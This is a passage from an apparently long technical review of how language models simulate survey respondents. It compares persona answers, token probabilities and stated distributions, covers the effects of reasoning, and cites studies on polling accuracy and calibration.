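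The method makes each persona's answers more varied. On 20 questions, the normalised entropy of repeated answers from the same persona rose from 0.09 to 0.35, and accuracy improved most on the questions where entropy rose most.

The researchers recognise that this improvement could be misleading. When answers are very concentrated, almost any added variation reduces the TV, even if it is unrelated to anyone's opinion. As the census experiment showed, shuffling the options turns a preference for a letter or position into a flatter distribution. GPT-4o's score of 0.36 is also close to the 0.381 for a uniform guess on other OpinionQA questions, so the lower TV alone is weak evidence of better simulation.

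The researchers give three reasons to think the method adds more than noise. The first is that the number of questions with a statistically significant party difference rose from 27 to 33 out of 50. Adding the same noise to every persona would have made Democrats and Republicans more alike.

Second, the party differences became somewhat more realistic. GPT-4o got the direction of the difference right on 19 of the 25 questions with enough data, up from 16, and the correlation with the real differences rose from 0.57 to 0.68. With so few questions, these small improvements could be due to chance.

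Third, the pooled answers moved towards the model's own stated distributions. For Qwen3 8B, the TV between the two fell from 0.507 to 0.291, which is smaller than the pooled answers' TV from a uniform distribution, 0.360. The pattern was similar for Qwen2.5. This is good evidence that the answers did not simply become uniform, although some of the added variation could still be noise.

The method's benefits are also less clear outside five-point scales. On eight two-option questions, it increased Qwen2.5's TV from 0.150 to 0.222. For open questions, such as a person's job or home city, the researchers could vary only the wording. This made four small models' answers considerably more varied, but the researchers did not compare them with people's answers, so it is unknown whether they became more accurate.

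The model can also state probabilities for each persona, as Chen and colleagues had it do, and a random number generator can then draw an answer from them. Jang and colleagues did not compare their method with this one. They say that neither varied prompts nor stated distributions can supply knowledge a model lacks. They add that without survey data for a new population, nobody can check in advance whether a stated distribution is accurate. They also have no explanation for why changing the order or wording changes an answer that is otherwise almost fixed.

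They suspect that a lasting solution requires different training, such as rewarding groups of answers instead of single answers. They did not try this, but *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, described in the previous section, used a reward of this kind, based on answer frequencies, and it made distributions more accurate.

### How narrow answers distort groups

If each persona always gives its group's most common answer, the effect on group differences depends on which answer is most common in each group. In the invented example below, there are equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and the model correctly predicts each party's majority opinion.

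| | Democrats who agree | Republicans who agree | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, real people | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Question 1, simulated people | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Question 2, real people | 90% | 56% | 73% |
| Question 2, simulated people | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the first question, the simulation gets the overall result right but turns a 20-percentage-point difference into a 100-point one. On the second, it removes a 34-point difference and shows everyone agreeing. The same tendency can exaggerate some group differences and erase others.

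In an early simulation, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*) had GPT-3.5 Turbo adopt personas with demographic and political characteristics and rate how each persona felt towards social and political groups. The simulated ratings varied less than those of real survey respondents.

In September 2026, Pew Research Center, whose polls are the source of OpinionQA, published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026). The report compared high-quality polls with surveys of "digital twins", respondents that a model simulates from personal profiles. The digital twins gave poor estimates of public opinion, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. They also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal (see the chapter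 *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). The exaggerated differences and near-universal answers both fit the example above, although narrow answers may not be their only cause.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026) reported a broader test of group differences, comparing persona answers from three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada on topics including health, crime, work and politics. It grouped people by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than the survey's average answer applied to every group.

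The survey average is hard to beat because it comes from real responses and many groups are close to it. Suppose 63% of women and 57% of men agree with a statement, and the average is 60%. The average misses each group by three points. A model that predicts 73% for women and 67% for men gets the difference between them exactly right but misses each group by ten points. Doing worse than the average therefore doesn't prove that a model is wrong about how groups differ.

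Other results from the study are more direct evidence of such misunderstanding. The models rarely reproduced which groups differed most. They made differences between groups too small on some topics and too large on others, and different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. They were also less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, which makes these simulations less reliable for studying disadvantaged groups.

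*Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models made groups look more alike than they are. Differences in attitudes shrank or reversed, most sharply between religious and ethnic groups, while differences in people's circumstances remained. Narrow answers can explain why differences shrink, but a reversal suggests that the model is wrong about which group holds which opinion. The finding about circumstances conflicts with Ratto's results, in which models erased group differences in access to services and other personal experiences. The choice of surveys and models may matter, so neither pattern is safe to assume in a new simulation.

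The Pew report and Ratto's study both test simulated respondents, not stated distributions. Their results are strong reasons not to replace survey participants with personas, but they do not show how accurately the same models would estimate a group's percentages if asked directly. Stated probabilities may share some of the problems, since Chen and colleagues found that models still stereotyped groups when asked for probabilities.

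Accuracy also seems to depend on the subject of the question. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested popular commercial approaches to simulating survey respondents. They did the study for Verasight, which surveys real people and so has a commercial interest in the result. One simulation, THESEUS, came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by up to 12.8 points. Models have probably seen many published polls on the familiar questions, so accuracy there is weak evidence that a simulation can replace a poll on a new subject.

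Elections test simulated surveys against results that could not have been in any model's training data. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, simulated surveys of 14 races had a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties. Averages of real polls from the same day had an error of 6.4 points. With only 14 races, the difference could partly be luck.

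When Morris and colleagues increased the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000, the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A larger sample reduces random error, but it cannot correct a mistake that the simulated respondents share.

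## When the stated distribution and the chosen answer disagree

A model's stated distribution is usually closer to survey results than its simulated answers are. But a model asked to answer as a Mongolian or a Democrat gives a single answer, which may not be the option with the highest stated percentage. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens. On questions from the World Values Survey, the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the option with the highest token probability 37% of the time, averaged over three open models.

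### Too flat and too narrow

The researchers told each model to answer as a typical respondent from one of 66 countries and regions. They collected token probabilities, which they treat as the model's behaviour, and stated distributions, which they treat as its knowledge of the group.

| Model | Alignment, token | Alignment, stated | Accuracy of top option, token | Accuracy of top option, stated | Same top option |
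|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.765 | 0.875 | 0.799 | 0.809 | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.804 | 0.865 | 0.813 | 0.791 | 62.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.779 | 0.843 | 0.748 | 0.765 | 60.5% |

The alignment score is 1 for a perfect match. The accuracy columns show how close a distribution's top option is to people's most common answer, with partial credit for near misses. On a four-point scale, for example, an answer one step away scores 0.67.

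The stated distributions had clearly better alignment, but their top options were no more reliable than those of the token probabilities. Their advantage came from their spread. When the prompt named no country, average normalised entropy ranged across models from 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated distributions and from 0.17 to 0.51 for the token probabilities. The human answers averaged 0.766, so the stated distributions were somewhat too flat and the token probabilities far too narrow.

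The two top options were about equally accurate but differed on more than a third of questions. Each must therefore have been better than the other on some questions, so neither can safely be used to correct the other.

### How Mongolia came second

Mongolia came second in OLMo's country ranking because OLMo's distributions were the flattest of the three models' and Mongolia's answers were nearly uniform. The prompt named no country, so OLMo gave one distribution per question, and the ranking shows only which countries' answers were closest to it.

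| | United States | Mongolia | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo's stated distributions | 0.892 | 0.888 | 0.767 |
| Uniform guess | 0.800 | 0.863 | 0.750 |
| Error removed, compared with a uniform guess | 46% | 18% | 7% |

The last row uses the same idea as the SimBench score. It shows that OLMo's answers contain much more information about American opinion than about Mongolian opinion, although the two alignment scores are almost equal. A uniform guess scores 0.863 for Mongolia, the same as OLMo's score for Brazil, which ranked 21st.

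With the five other models that Liu and colleagues tested, Mongolia ranked between 8th and 26th. Its second place is therefore specific to OLMo.

### Mixing the two distributions

Liu and colleagues propose combining the two distributions into one that keeps the spread of the stated percentages but has the same top option as the token probabilities:

D = w × token + (1 − w) × stated

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose that on the vaccine question the token probabilities are 85/10/3/2 and the stated distribution is 25/40/25/10. The first option leads in the mixture if

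85w + 25(1 − w) > 10w + 40(1 − w)

which simplifies to 90w > 15, or w > 1/6. At exactly 1/6, the first two options tie at 35%.

The effect on accuracy depends on what people actually answer. The table gives the TV for two possible survey results.

| Distribution | Shares | TV if people answer 40/35/15/10 | TV if people answer 25/40/25/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 85/10/3/2 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
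| Stated distribution | 25/40/25/10 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Mixture, w = 1/6 | 35/35/21/9 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Mixture, w = 0.4 | 49/28/16/7 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Mixing the two distributions helps in the first case because they err in opposite directions, but hurts in the second because the stated distribution was already right.

The researchers tested the method on the three datasets from the benchmark by Meister and colleagues, using the three open models plus GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They fitted one weight for each model and dataset by minimising

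TV(D, stated) + λ × shortfall

where the shortfall is how far the model's chosen option trails the leading option in the mixture, or 0 if it leads. A larger λ puts more importance on agreement. They chose λ for each model to maximise the agreement rate minus the TV from the human answers, and tested the weights on questions left out of the fitting. The weights ranged from 0.20 to 0.89 and averaged about 0.45.

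On average, the mixture's top option matched the model's chosen option on 95.6% of questions, up from 71.6% for the stated distributions. The TV from the human answers rose from 28.8% to 33.8%, which Liu and colleagues call a slight increase. In the benchmark by Meister and colleagues, a uniform guess had an average TV of 36.3% on these datasets, so mixing appears to lose about two-thirds of the stated distributions' advantage over it. Liu and colleagues used more countries, so their baseline may differ a little.

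The mixture's average entropy was 0.73, very close to the human value of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for the stated distributions. Averaging a distribution that is too flat with one that is too narrow will often give about the right spread, even when the result is less accurate. Here the total variation distance rose, so the mixture had a more realistic spread but put more of the probability on the wrong options.

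The mixture produces agreement by design, so the high agreement rate is not evidence that it resolves the conflict either. A researcher who has both distributions could get complete agreement by calculating the smallest sufficient weight for each question, as in the example above, or by swapping the stated percentages of the two options, which turns 25/40/25/10 into 40/25/25/10. None of these methods explains why the model gave two different answers.

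Liu and colleagues' overall score, agreement minus TV, also favours the token probabilities, which agree with themselves by definition. They score 0.49 on average despite a TV of about 51%, while the stated distributions score only 0.43 with a TV of 29%. The mixture scores highest, at 0.62. Someone who only wants to estimate public opinion has no reason to count agreement and should prefer the stated distributions.

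Using the mixture also changed the country rankings. Mongolia fell from 2nd to 10th for OLMo, and by 11 places on average over the six models, while the Netherlands rose by 15. Liu and colleagues see this as a correction. As evidence, they compared the alignment scores of 11 countries with the models' accuracy on BLEnD, a test of knowledge about everyday culture, such as food and celebrations. Across six models and two kinds of question, accuracy correlated more strongly with the mixture's scores than with the stated distributions' scores in 10 of 12 cases.

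That is weak support. The 12 cases all use the same 11 countries, which do not include Mongolia. A narrower distribution also tends to fit countries with evenly spread answers less well, whatever the model knows about them, so Mongolia would probably have fallen anyway. Comparing each score with that of a uniform guess addresses the problem more directly and doesn't require token probabilities.

### Should the two answers agree?

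Liu and colleagues conclude from the mismatches that the models' knowledge does not match their behaviour. Differences in spread would not show this, because the best single guess is always the most common answer, as with the biased coin. For the same reason, it is more surprising when the stated distribution and the chosen answers have different top options.

The prompt asked for a typical respondent's answer, which may not be the most common answer. If people split 40/15/15/30 on the vaccine question, the most common answer is "a lot", but the median respondent would say "somewhat". A model could state this distribution correctly and still reasonably choose "somewhat" in character.

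Some mismatches may also be unimportant. A mismatch lowers the agreement rate equally whether the stated distribution is 31/30/20/19 or 70/20/5/5, although the conflict is much larger in the second case. Near-ties are probably common because the stated distributions are so flat. Bias toward certain option letters or positions could have caused other mismatches, since the method description doesn't mention averaging over option orders.

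Other experiments suggest that some of the conflict is real. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) used the Trust Game, in which one player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The amount sent triples, and the second player decides how much to return. The researchers asked three models how much people with different characteristics would send on average, then had the same models play the game as 50 described people.

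They compared the predicted order of the groups with the order in the simulation, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The median over nine characteristics was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.00 for Llama 3.1 8B. For education, the correlation was negative for all three models. With only 50 people, some groups must have been very small, so part of the disagreement could be due to chance. But this comparison depends only on how the groups rank in trust, not on the spread of answers.

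Mannekote and colleagues also tried adding the model's own predictions to the role-playing prompt. This improved consistency in some models, but adding predictions chosen by the researchers tended to reduce it. Unlike the mixture, which adjusts the reported numbers afterwards, this approach is meant to change what the model does.

A model can also contradict itself when the prompt contains all the information it needs. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3.3-70B the rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital workers inside and outside surgical wards. In a multiple-choice question about a worker's chance of anxiety, the model gave 99.96% probability to the correct answer, 11%. When it continued a conversation about the same worker, it first picked anxiety as the most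 likely condition, then calculated a higher probability for burnout (about 15%) than for anxiety (about 11%).

This is only one example, but Mondal and colleagues found similar problems in other models and scenarios. Unlike a survey question, the example has a correct answer, which the model could calculate. The error therefore can't be due to an ambiguous request or a lack of knowledge.

### First tokens and written answers

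Liu and colleagues' interpretation also assumes that the option letter with the highest probability is the answer the model would give. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested this on six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They used 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues, each with the options in ten orders. For every question, they compared the letter that had the highest first-token probability to the answer in the model's full written reply. A second model matched these replies to the options with 99% accuracy.

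The option with the highest first-token probability differed from the written answer on 66.2% of questions for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. One reason is that a reply may begin with a word such as "Sure", so the first token is not an answer. Refusals explain some of the other mismatches, but not all. The smallest Llama 2 model declined to answer about half of the questions, yet one option still had the highest first-token probability.

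Stricter instructions generally helped, but an example of the answer format could make things worse. When the prompt contained a dummy question followed by "Answer: C", the first-token method selected C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model. When the prompt had no example and instructed the model to start with a single letter, the method selected C 32% of the time. The written answers were more evenly distributed. Liu and colleagues' prompts also began with five example answers, whose letters may have had a similar but probably weaker effect.

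Written answers were also more consistent across option orders for five of the six models. Some of this consistency may come from refusals, since a model that refuses a question every time counts as perfectly consistent. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up study, tested more changes to the prompts and again found that written answers were more robust. The two methods were about equally robust only for a Mistral model whose first tokens matched its written answers.

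Wang and colleagues tested old models, and the mismatch was smaller in larger ones, so it may be small in the 70-billion-parameter models that Liu and colleagues studied. But the problem can still occur in newer models without the researcher noticing. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. In the same prompt, they then asked how many of 100 readers would answer that question correctly, and permitted only the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

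Several models began by answering the quoted question. In one case, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of almost 1, and the five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹². Rescaling those five probabilities to sum to 1 still produced an ordinary-looking distribution. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the resulting forecasts were no better than chance at distinguishing readers who answered correctly from those who did not.

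Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability a model gives the permitted options before rescaling. With their prompt, the median total was below 0.5 for all nine models tested. Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the median above 0.5 for all nine. It also made the Qwen3 forecasts somewhat informative, though they were still slightly less accurate than always forecasting 50%.

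A low total probability does not always make the rescaled numbers useless. In another test, the words "True" and "False" had almost no probability, but their relative size was still a good predictor of whether the model's answer to a trivia question was correct. Liu and colleagues' prompt contained no competing instruction and required a single character, so it probably avoided the worst of these problems. Reporting the total would show whether it did.

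*Survey Response Generation* compares eight ways of getting answers from ten open models, using four surveys from the United States and Germany. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, the researchers measured how well a simulated person's answers agreed when the order or labelling of the options changed, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. First-token probabilities scored 0.27, stated distributions 0.60 and written single choices 0.74.

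Written choices also best predicted how an individual voted, while stated distributions were generally best for groups, even though the models gave them for each person separately. On the two German election surveys, the groups' average TV was 0.22 and 0.30 lower with stated distributions than with first-token probabilities. On the 2016 American election, the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

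These results suggest using different methods for different purposes. They also suggest that written choices measure a model's behaviour better than token probabilities do. A method that matches the model's choice may still not match a person's. On the World Values Survey, Chen and colleagues found that models predicted individuals' answers 11 to 22 percentage points less accurately than a table of the most common answer among people with the same demographics.

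### One airport or thirty-five

The two methods can also disagree strongly when their top options are the same. The October 2026 study *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* asked models where a traveller would fly, with 300 American airports to choose from. In a pilot test, Llama-3.3-70B chose one destination for a traveller from Indianapolis in each of 300 calls. At a temperature of 0.2, it chose Chicago O'Hare every time. At a temperature of 1, it chose O'Hare 97% of the time and Midway, Chicago's other large airport, 3% of the time.

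When the model stated probabilities instead, 20 replies at the lower temperature named 35 different airports, and the five most likely together had a 58% share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the single choices and the stated distribution was 0.64 at the lower temperature and 0.61 at the higher one.

The study prints a sample reply in which O'Hare also comes first, with a probability of 15%. If that reply is typical, Liu and colleagues' agreement rate would count the two methods as consistent, although one gives O'Hare 15% and the other 100%. Agreement on the top option is therefore weak evidence that repeated answers would reproduce the stated distribution, and Jang and colleagues' work suggests that they usually would not.

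The airport test somewhat exaggerates the conflict because its two requests differed. For the stated distribution, the model planned a year of travel, which could include several trips, while for each single choice it picked one destination. A traveller whose most likely trip is to Chicago could consistently name O'Hare and still visit many other places.

The study's main experiments also give a reason to be cautious about calling stated distributions knowledge. The 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama models stated the same most likely destination for only 6 of 20 traveller descriptions, and the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter models for only 1. When two models state conflicting distributions for the same travellers, at most one can be right, and the study has no data on real travel choices to check them against. Across nine models, only 40% of the replies had probabilities that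 summed to between 0.95 and 1.05 before rescaling.

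## Does reasoning first give a better distribution?

On a survey question, a chain of thought could help a model recall relevant polls or consider who would choose each option. It could also lead the model to argue for one option and then give it nearly all the probability. The effect may depend on whether the reasoning ends in a single answer or in percentages for all the options.

### How people and reasoning models rate likelihood

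*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, February 2026) compared people with eight reasoning models on a simpler task than a survey question. Participants read a situation and a possible effect, then rated how likely the effect was from 0 to 100. For example, they rated how likely it was that a drought had killed the crops, or that it had contaminated the water. Between 25 and 30 people rated each of the 210 pairs of situation and effect.

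People disagreed most about moderately likely effects and least about effects that were very likely or very unlikely. This disagreement was not just careless answering, because when 30 new participants rated 30 of the pairs, their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the original ones and the spread of ratings was similar.

The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers asked each model for a single rating 30 times per pair and pooled the replies. They never asked a model how people's ratings would be distributed, so the results cover only distributions built from repeated answers.

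They measured spread with differential entropy, which extends entropy to continuous scales:

h = −∫ f(x) log f(x) dx

where f is the density of the ratings. If ratings are spread evenly over an interval of width w, h equals log w. It falls as the interval narrows and becomes negative when the interval is less than one point wide.

Gemini 3's ratings varied less than people's on all 210 pairs, and the other models' almost never varied more. The models also rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale. As a result, they matched people best on the clearly likely and clearly unlikely effects, and worst where people disagreed.

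Pooling the ratings of all eight models brought the distribution closer to the human one, because different models tended to give different numbers. But the pooled ratings were still much further from the original human ratings than a second group of people's ratings were. Each model repeated itself, so the eight together gave only a few distinct ratings, and all of them tended to avoid the middle of the scale.

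The test is demanding because it compares about 28 different people with one model answering 30 times. One person who rated the same pair 30 times would probably repeat themselves too. Kamath and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the models a different persona for each rating on 30 of the pairs. This sometimes added a little variation, but never as much as people showed. Raising the temperature added more, but many replies turned into endless random tokens before the ratings became as varied as people's.

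Raising reasoning effort from low to high did not significantly change any model's median rating on the same 30 pairs either. Similarly, SimBench found that reasoning effort had a small and inconsistent effect.

The researchers left Claude Opus 4.6 out of the main results because it behaved so differently from the other models. It typically gave the same rating in all 30 calls. At low and medium effort, every reply was exactly ten tokens long, so the model had probably not reasoned at all. Even at high effort, only about 20% of replies came with a reasoning summary. Turning on a model's reasoning setting therefore does not guarantee that it will reason about every question.

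### Why weighing alternatives need not vary the answers

The models gave narrow ratings even though their reasoning usually covered other possibilities. The researchers read 100 randomly chosen chains of thought and found that 90 explicitly covered alternatives. For example, when Kimi K2 had to judge whether someone with a flat bicycle tyre would pump air into it, its reasoning included the possibility that the person would leave the tyre flat, replace it or take the bicycle to a shop.

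Models also tended to write longer chains about pairs on which people disagreed more. The rank correlation between chain length and the spread of human ratings was 0.50 for Gemini 3, 0.36 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.30 for GPT-5 and 0.14 for GLM-4.6. Chain length may therefore contain some information about human disagreement that the models' ratings leave out. But people disagreed most about effects of middling likelihood, and models may simply write more about those effects. Chain length was more weakly correlated with how long people took to respond, at 0.25 or less.

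A model can discuss several possibilities and still give nearly the same number every time, because the number already takes them into account. Suppose the model's reasoning gives the cyclist a 70% chance of pumping up the tyre, a 20% chance of taking the bicycle to a shop and a 10% chance of doing something else. The model should then rate pumping up the tyre at 70, and it should give 70 again if its next chain of reasoning assigns the same chances. People's ratings vary because people weigh the alternatives differently, and a single chain that mentions every alternative does not reproduce those differences.

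The same applies when a model chooses one option in a survey. Over many calls, the probability of an option is

P(option) = Σ P(chain) × P(option | chain)

where the sum runs over all the chains the model could write. Once a chain has concluded that the respondent would choose "a lot", the probability of "a lot" is close to 1, however carefully the chain discussed the other options. The answers vary only if different chains reach different conclusions. If 95 of 100 chains about the vaccine question conclude in favour of "a lot", the pooled answers will be about 95% "a lot", even if every chain mentions that many people trust vaccines only somewhat.

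A stated distribution avoids this problem, since the model can include in its answer the alternatives it considered while reasoning. Whether the reasoning makes the percentages more accurate is a separate question.

### Reasoning before stating percentages

An appendix to *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* compares an ordinary prompt with one that asks for reasoning first, using Claude 3.5 and the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2 7B. The questions come from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and the Wellcome Global Monitor, an international survey about science and health. The table gives the alignment scores of the stated distributions, where 100 is a perfect match.

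| Survey | Group named in prompt? | Claude 3.5, direct | Claude 3.5, reasoning | OLMo-2 7B, direct | OLMo-2 7B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome | No | 89.3 | 88.8 | 59.8 | 86.1 |
| OpinionQA | No | 91.7 | 89.9 | 65.4 | 85.2 |
| World Values Survey | No | 75.2 | 80.3 | 86.6 | 86.5 |
| Wellcome | Yes | 89.0 | 79.7 | 69.8 | 81.8 |
| OpinionQA | Yes | 91.9 | 80.3 | 68.5 | 82.9 |
| World Values Survey | Yes | 75.6 | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.7 |

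Reasoning improved OLMo's scores by 12 to 26 points on two of the surveys and left them almost unchanged on the third. Claude gained 4 to 5 points on the World Values Survey but did worse on the other two. On those two, it lost 9 to 12 points when the prompt named a group and only a little when it didn't. After reasoning about a named group, Claude scored lower than the much smaller OLMo on all three surveys.

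OLMo may have gained more from reasoning than Claude because it had more room to improve. Claude already had high scores on two of the surveys without reasoning. Turning a general idea of public opinion into percentages is hard for a small model, and a chain of thought lets it do this in steps.

The researchers read Claude's replies and found that reasoning about a named group sometimes exaggerated how that group differed from others. On a question about how much people knew about science, Claude noted that men generally report more confidence in their scientific knowledge than women do, then stated a distribution that was more skewed than the real one. A true statement about the direction of a difference can lead to this error because it doesn't give the size. If 30% of men and 25% of women claimed to know a lot, a model that has just written about the difference might state 45% and 15%.

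This explanation fits the larger losses with named groups, but it comes from reading examples, and the researchers did not measure how often it happened. It does not explain why Claude improved on the World Values Survey with the same kind of prompt. The test set holds only about a tenth of the study's 92 questions, so each average score covers many groups but few questions. Differences of a few points could easily depend on which questions were included.

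The way developers train a model to reason may also matter. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) tested models on predicting how people disagreed when labelling the same material, and found that a chain of thought could help models trained on human preferences. Models trained by rewarding answers that a program can check, which typically write much longer chains, consistently did worse on the items with the most disagreement.

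When the researchers instead asked for the single most likely label and sampled repeatedly, the models trained on checkable answers were better at identifying the majority label in 62.5% of comparisons. Training on questions with one right answer may help a model identify the most popular option but not estimate how many people chose the others. The two kinds of model differ in their training as well as in how long they reason, so the reasoning itself may not explain these results.

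Claude 3.5 dates from 2024, and no one appears to have published a similar comparison of the distributions that the leading models of 2026 state with and without reasoning.

### Eight methods on four surveys

*Survey Response Generation* compares eight methods, testing reasoning and stated distributions in separate arms. Its surveys cover the 2016 American election, the 2017 and 2025 German elections, and seven Pew questions about social change.

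In the reasoning arm, the model wrote out its reasoning and then chose one option. In the stated-distribution arm, it gave a probability for every option without reasoning first. In another arm, the model wrote freely about the question and then turned its own text into a distribution. The table shows the average distance between simulated and real answers within groups, calculated from the study's regression results. The distance is total variation (TV) for the elections and Wasserstein for the Pew questions.

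| Survey | One choice, no reasoning | Reasoning, then one choice | Stated distribution, no reasoning | Free text, then distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US election 2016 | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.320 | 0.338 |
| German election 2017 | 0.331 | 0.266 | 0.223 | 0.214 |
| German election 2025 | 0.235 | 0.224 | 0.223 | 0.231 |
| Pew, social change | 0.070 | 0.062 | 0.075 | 0.077 |

Reasoning before a single choice clearly helped on the 2017 German election, but the improvement was not statistically significant on the 2016 and 2025 elections. Stating a distribution without reasoning helped more on the 2016 and 2017 elections, and the two methods were practically equal on the 2025 election. Reasoning before a single choice did better than stating a distribution only on the Pew questions.

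These figures apply to the regression's reference case, Llama 3.1 8B with the answer options written out in full. The best method could be different for another model, because the regression allows each method's effect to vary between models.

The table also cannot show how reasoning affects a stated distribution, because the model gives only one answer after reasoning. The closest test is to let the model write freely first, but the second step then mostly classifies text that may already favour one option. The prompt for that step includes the question of whether the text expresses a preference for exactly one of the options.

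Qwen3 allows a more direct test because its reasoning can be turned on and off. Researchers ran both settings with all eight methods, including stated distributions. Reasoning did not consistently bring groups' distributions closer to the real ones, and it took far more computing time.

For single choices, the effect of Qwen3's reasoning depended on model size. With 8 billion parameters, reasoning reduced the distance by 0.03 to 0.04 on the two German elections and hardly changed it on the American one. With 32 billion parameters, it increased the distance on all three elections, by 0.01 to 0.06. Both sizes improved with reasoning on the Pew questions. The election results resemble those for Claude and OLMo, where the small model also gained more from reasoning, but four models in two quite different experiments are too few to establish a rule.

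### Committing to one justification

A model that has seen election results and polls in training might use its reasoning to recall them. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim et al., 2026) largely removed this possibility by using an unpublished Korean survey from 2010. In it, 52 people in their twenties said which of three instant noodle brands they would buy, if any, and how many packs, under 12 promotions. Ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeatedly answered the survey as these people.

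Reasoning first moved the models' distributions further from the human answers on average. The mean Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.264 when the models answered directly, 0.286 when they reasoned freely and 0.290 when they reasoned in a set structure. Reasoning also made the models slightly worse at predicting how choices differed between promotions. Moon and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought narrows a model's answers by committing it to one justification. This fits the formula above, but they did not test whether individual chains had this effect.

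Reasoning also had a modest effect. By the researchers' own figures, it mattered less than the format of the persona, although they call it the largest of the prompt changes they tried. Giving a person's details as structured data instead of prose reduced the divergence from 0.283 to 0.237.

If reasoning narrows answers by favouring one conclusion, the narrowing should also depend on which conclusions training rewards. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* provides some evidence for this. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to reason about a described respondent and then give one answer. A reward for matching each person's answer favours reasoning that always ends in the majority answer, for the same reason that it is best to always guess the likelier side of the biased coin.

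The researchers' alternative adds a second reward based on the group. For options without an order, it equals

human share of the chosen option − model's recent share of that option

Suppose people with a certain description split 60/40 between two options, but the model has recently been splitting 90/10. The group reward is then −0.30 for the majority answer and +0.30 for the minority answer, and it becomes zero for both once the shares match. On questions left out of training, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.120 for the untrained model, 0.103 after training with the reward for individual answers, and 0.088 with the group reward added. All three versions reasoned before answering, so reasoning alone does not determine how narrow the answers are. The experiment covers only one small model and one dataset.

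### Dividing confidence among candidate answers

*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) changed what the model had to produce from its reasoning, whereas the experiments so far changed whether it reasoned at all. It used questions with a correct answer, and all three prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. One prompt asked for an answer and a confidence, another for two guesses with a probability for each, and the third for a probability distribution over all the possible answers.

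On open questions, the third prompt required the model to propose fewer than five candidates, include "None of the above" for everything else, and assign probabilities that summed to 1. A model that rates each guess separately can contradict itself, as in the paper's example, where two competing guesses get a combined probability of 110%. When the probabilities must sum to 1, the model can raise one candidate's probability only by lowering another's, so its reasoning has to compare them.

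The table gives the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, using the most likely candidate as the model's answer.

| Model and type of question | One answer with confidence | Two guesses | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-4B, open | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 |
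| GPT-4.1, open | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |

Asking for the full distribution instead of a single confidence roughly halved the error and hardly changed accuracy. The models' confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better. For GPT-4.1 on multiple-choice questions, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 65% to 76%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to more careful reasoning, and give an example of the model assessing each option and checking its arithmetic. A longer prompt with detailed advice, such as considering alternative approaches, did not improve results further. This suggests that the required output caused the improvement, rather than extra encouragement to think.

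Part of the improvement in calibration comes simply from making the probabilities sum to 1. When the researchers dropped that requirement from the prompt and rescaled the model's numbers afterwards, the calibration error on multiple-choice questions was even lower than with the full method, at 0.145 for Qwen3-4B and 0.109 for GPT-4.1. Rescaling lowers confidence whenever the original numbers sum to more than 1, which helps an overconfident model regardless of its reasoning. But the rescaled numbers were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially on open questions, so the model's comparison of the candidate answers seems to add information.

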